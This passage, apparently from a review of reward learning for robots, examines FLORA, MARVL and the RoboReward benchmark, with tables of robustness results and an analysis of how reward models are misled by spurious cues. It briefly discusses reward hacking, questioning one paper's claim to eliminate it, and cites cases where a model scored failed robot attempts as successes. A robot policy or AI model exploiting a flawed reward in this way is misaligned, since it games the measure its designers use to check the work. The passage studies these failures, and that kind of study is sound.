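Another approach discards appearance before learning begins. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLORA, which learns a reward from five demonstration videos. A person or a detection model first marks the gripper, the object and the target in one reference image, which takes a person about a minute per type of task. Another vision model finds the same regions at the start of each new video, and a tracker follows points on them in three dimensions. FLORA then expresses the points' positions relative to the objects. The reward takes only these movements as input, which leave out background details such as the tablecloth.

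A language model, GPT-4.1, writes a short program that turns the movements into a progress score. An optimiser tunes the program's numbers, such as the distance that counts as touching, on three of the demonstrations. All five demonstrations are used to choose between programs, and GPT-4.1 revises the best ones. A good program should recognise the stages of the task and give scores that rise over time.

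The robot's reward at each step is the change in the progress score, a form of the potential shaping described earlier. With this reward alone, if the score climbs from 0 to 0.8 and falls back to 0 when the robot drops the object, the changes cancel out, and the robot receives no more reward than if it had never moved. FLORA therefore also records the highest milestone reached and gives a bonus for it that a later drop doesn't cancel.

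Xu and colleagues prove that this shaping doesn't change which policy is best for the original success signal, and conclude that it eliminates reward hacking. But the guarantee depends on that signal. If a classifier mistook a dark tablecloth for an open box, the shaping wouldn't correct the mistake. A poor progress score can also slow learning or misdirect it for a long time, even though the best policy in theory stays the same.

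### How well the motion reward transfers

In simulation, the researchers used each reward to rank a mix of successful, partly successful and random attempts at eight tasks, then compared that ranking with the true ranking. They then shifted the objects and gripper by 40 cm, rotated the camera by 30 degrees, or changed the objects' colour and scale. LIV and ReWiND, two rewards that learn from images and text, were also trained on the five demonstrations.

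| Reward | Original | New positions | New viewpoint | New colour and scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORA | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| ReWiND | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| LIV | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

FLORA had the best ranking in every column, but its score also fell the most. A reward that ignored colour and size completely should have kept its score in the last column. The tracker may have followed the altered objects less accurately, or the program may have relied on distances that no longer fitted their size. The paper attributes the other rewards' weaker results to visual overfitting, but by this measure they were already poor on the original scenes.

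FLORA's advantage is clearer on the real robot. The researchers learned a reward for opening a box, then reused it unchanged to train a Franka arm for 30 minutes in each altered scene. The table shows successes out of 20.

| Change | FLORA | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|
| Box moved by 5 cm in each direction | 20 | 10 |
| Box moved by 10 cm in each direction | 19 | 0 |
| Camera turned by nearly 45 degrees | 15 | 2 |
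| First new box | 18 | 0 |
| Second new box | 17 | 0 |

A policy trained only on the success signal never succeeded in these scenes. The viewpoint test changed only one irrelevant cue, and FLORA mostly passed it. The new boxes differed in colour, texture and scale at once, so it's unclear which difference caused ReWiND's failures there. The researchers didn't report changing the background or the lighting.

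Removing appearance from the input doesn't guarantee a good reward. When Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network that received the same movements, its scores had a 0.99 correlation with time over successful videos. But their correlation with the true ranking of mixed attempts was only 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the program. Even a score that measured only elapsed time would correlate perfectly with time on the successful videos. A network can't learn from five successful demonstrations to distinguish making progress from merely looking like a later part of the video.

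FLORA also needs varied demonstrations. On a lever-pulling task, its ranking score in new positions was 0.92 when the demonstrations covered the full range of positions, 0.71 when they covered half, and 0.17 when they covered an eighth. All three versions scored about 0.9 on the original task, so testing only on that task would not have revealed the problem.

The paper describes several tasks where FLORA would fail. The tracker can lose an object when something else hides it. If a peg jams in a hole, the robot must pull it back before trying again, but the progress score falls, which penalises the correct move. If every demonstration attaches a table's legs in the same order, the reward discourages other orders that would work equally well. The order of the legs is then a spurious feature, and it remains even though the reward uses only motion. FLORA would also struggle with preferences about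 appearance, such as stopping when the toast turns brown, because its tracked points contain no colour information.

### General vision-language rewards

A vision-language model, trained on images and text from many sources, can score a robot's behavior without any demonstrations. One method embeds the instruction and the camera image in the same space and uses the cosine similarity between the two embeddings as the reward. Ideally, an image of an open drawer will lie close to the words "open the drawer".

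Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, found that viewpoint can dominate an image's embedding. When they plotted embeddings from CLIP, a widely used model, for images of five simulated tasks from three viewpoints, the images grouped by viewpoint instead of by task. Since cosine similarity uses the whole embedding, the viewpoint can affect the reward, but the plot doesn't show how often this would make a failure score higher than a success. The similarity score also rose and fell erratically during a perfect demonstration.

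To separate scene from viewpoint, Zhou and colleagues retrain the model on 500 images with an encoder for each. They train a decoder to take the scene code of one image and the viewpoint code of another, and produce the first scene from the second viewpoint. This works only if each code holds its own kind of information. They then discard the viewpoint encoder, and in the new plot the images group by task.

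MARVL also reduces changes that don't point towards the goal. It computes the direction from the starting image's embedding to the goal image's, keeps movement along that direction, and multiplies all other movement by 1 − α. In the earlier example, if the start and goal images both have a blue cloth, the direction is (1, 0). With α = 0.9, hiding half the cloth then changes the embedding by 0.075 instead of 0.75. But if the goal image has a white cloth, the direction becomes (1, −1.5), and hiding the blue cloth counts as progress again. The method therefore needs start and goal images that differ only in what the task should change.

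MARVL outperformed earlier vision-language rewards on eight simulated tasks. The researchers collected the intermediate goal images by hand, though they also describe a way to generate them.

### A benchmark of whole videos

Newer models can score a full video. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 of them on 2,831 videos of 14 types of real robot. Each model read the instruction and scored the final result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). A human annotator had checked the correct score for every video. The table gives the average absolute error of selected models.

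| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B (the researchers' own) | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 |

Some models had built-in advantages in the ranking. The researchers' models trained on data from the same process that produced much of the benchmark, and GPT-5 mini helped check the labels before the human annotator did. Performance also varied widely between groups of videos, with GPT-5's error at 0.283 on one and 1.366 on another. Because these groups differ in robot, camera, scene and task at once, we can't tell from the variation which cue caused the errors.

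Most public robot videos show successes, so the researchers created training examples of failure by pairing successful videos with different instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot scores 5 for that instruction but 1 for "clean the pot on the stove". Both examples have the same background, lighting and robot, so none of these can explain the difference in score. The researchers also cut successful videos short to show incomplete attempts.

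When Lee and colleagues trained their smaller model without either kind of artificial failure, its error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. All the remaining failures in the training data came from one dataset recorded on a single robot platform, and every video from the other datasets had a score of 5, so the model could have learned to give a 5 whenever it saw a different robot. They didn't test for this shortcut, and attribute the higher error to a lack of varied failures, which is also plausible.

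They then used the scores to train a real arm, with 20 test trials per task.

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

### Misperception or a spurious cue

Lee and colleagues looked more closely at Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google DeepMind's model for reasoning about robots. In one video, the gripper missed the drawer's handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave a 5. In another, the drawer opened, but the model gave a 2. In a third, the gripper was still holding the toy monkey above the towel at the end, but the model gave a 5 for placing the toy on the towel.

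The researchers also asked the model to describe each video. It described a firm grip on the handle in the first, ended its description of the second before the drawer opened, and reported that the monkey was on the towel in the third. These errors look like misperception, since each score roughly fits the events the model described. But the descriptions came from a separate prompt, and an irrelevant cue may have caused the mistakes in them. A gripper beside a handle usually precedes an open drawer, so the model may have inferred events that the video didn't show.

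One wrong score cannot settle this. Suppose a tester films a drawer open and closed, first on a wooden table and then on a blue one, and keeps everything else the same. Three hypothetical models might give these scores.

| Model | Open, wood | Closed, wood | Open, blue | Closed, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the drawer correctly | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cannot tell whether the drawer moved | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
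| Follows the table's colour | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The second and third models both score the closed drawer on the wooden table too highly, so only the test on the blue table can distinguish them. The second model needs a better view or finer perception, while the third needs training data in which a wooden table doesn't predict success. The equivalent test for the gripper beside the handle would keep the drawer closed and vary the gripper's final position.

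Accuracy after a correlation is reversed can also distinguish misperception from reliance on a spurious cue. Misperception alone should leave a model near chance. The ordinary image-based model in the coloured-cube experiments fell far below chance on some tasks, which suggests it relied on a spurious cue.
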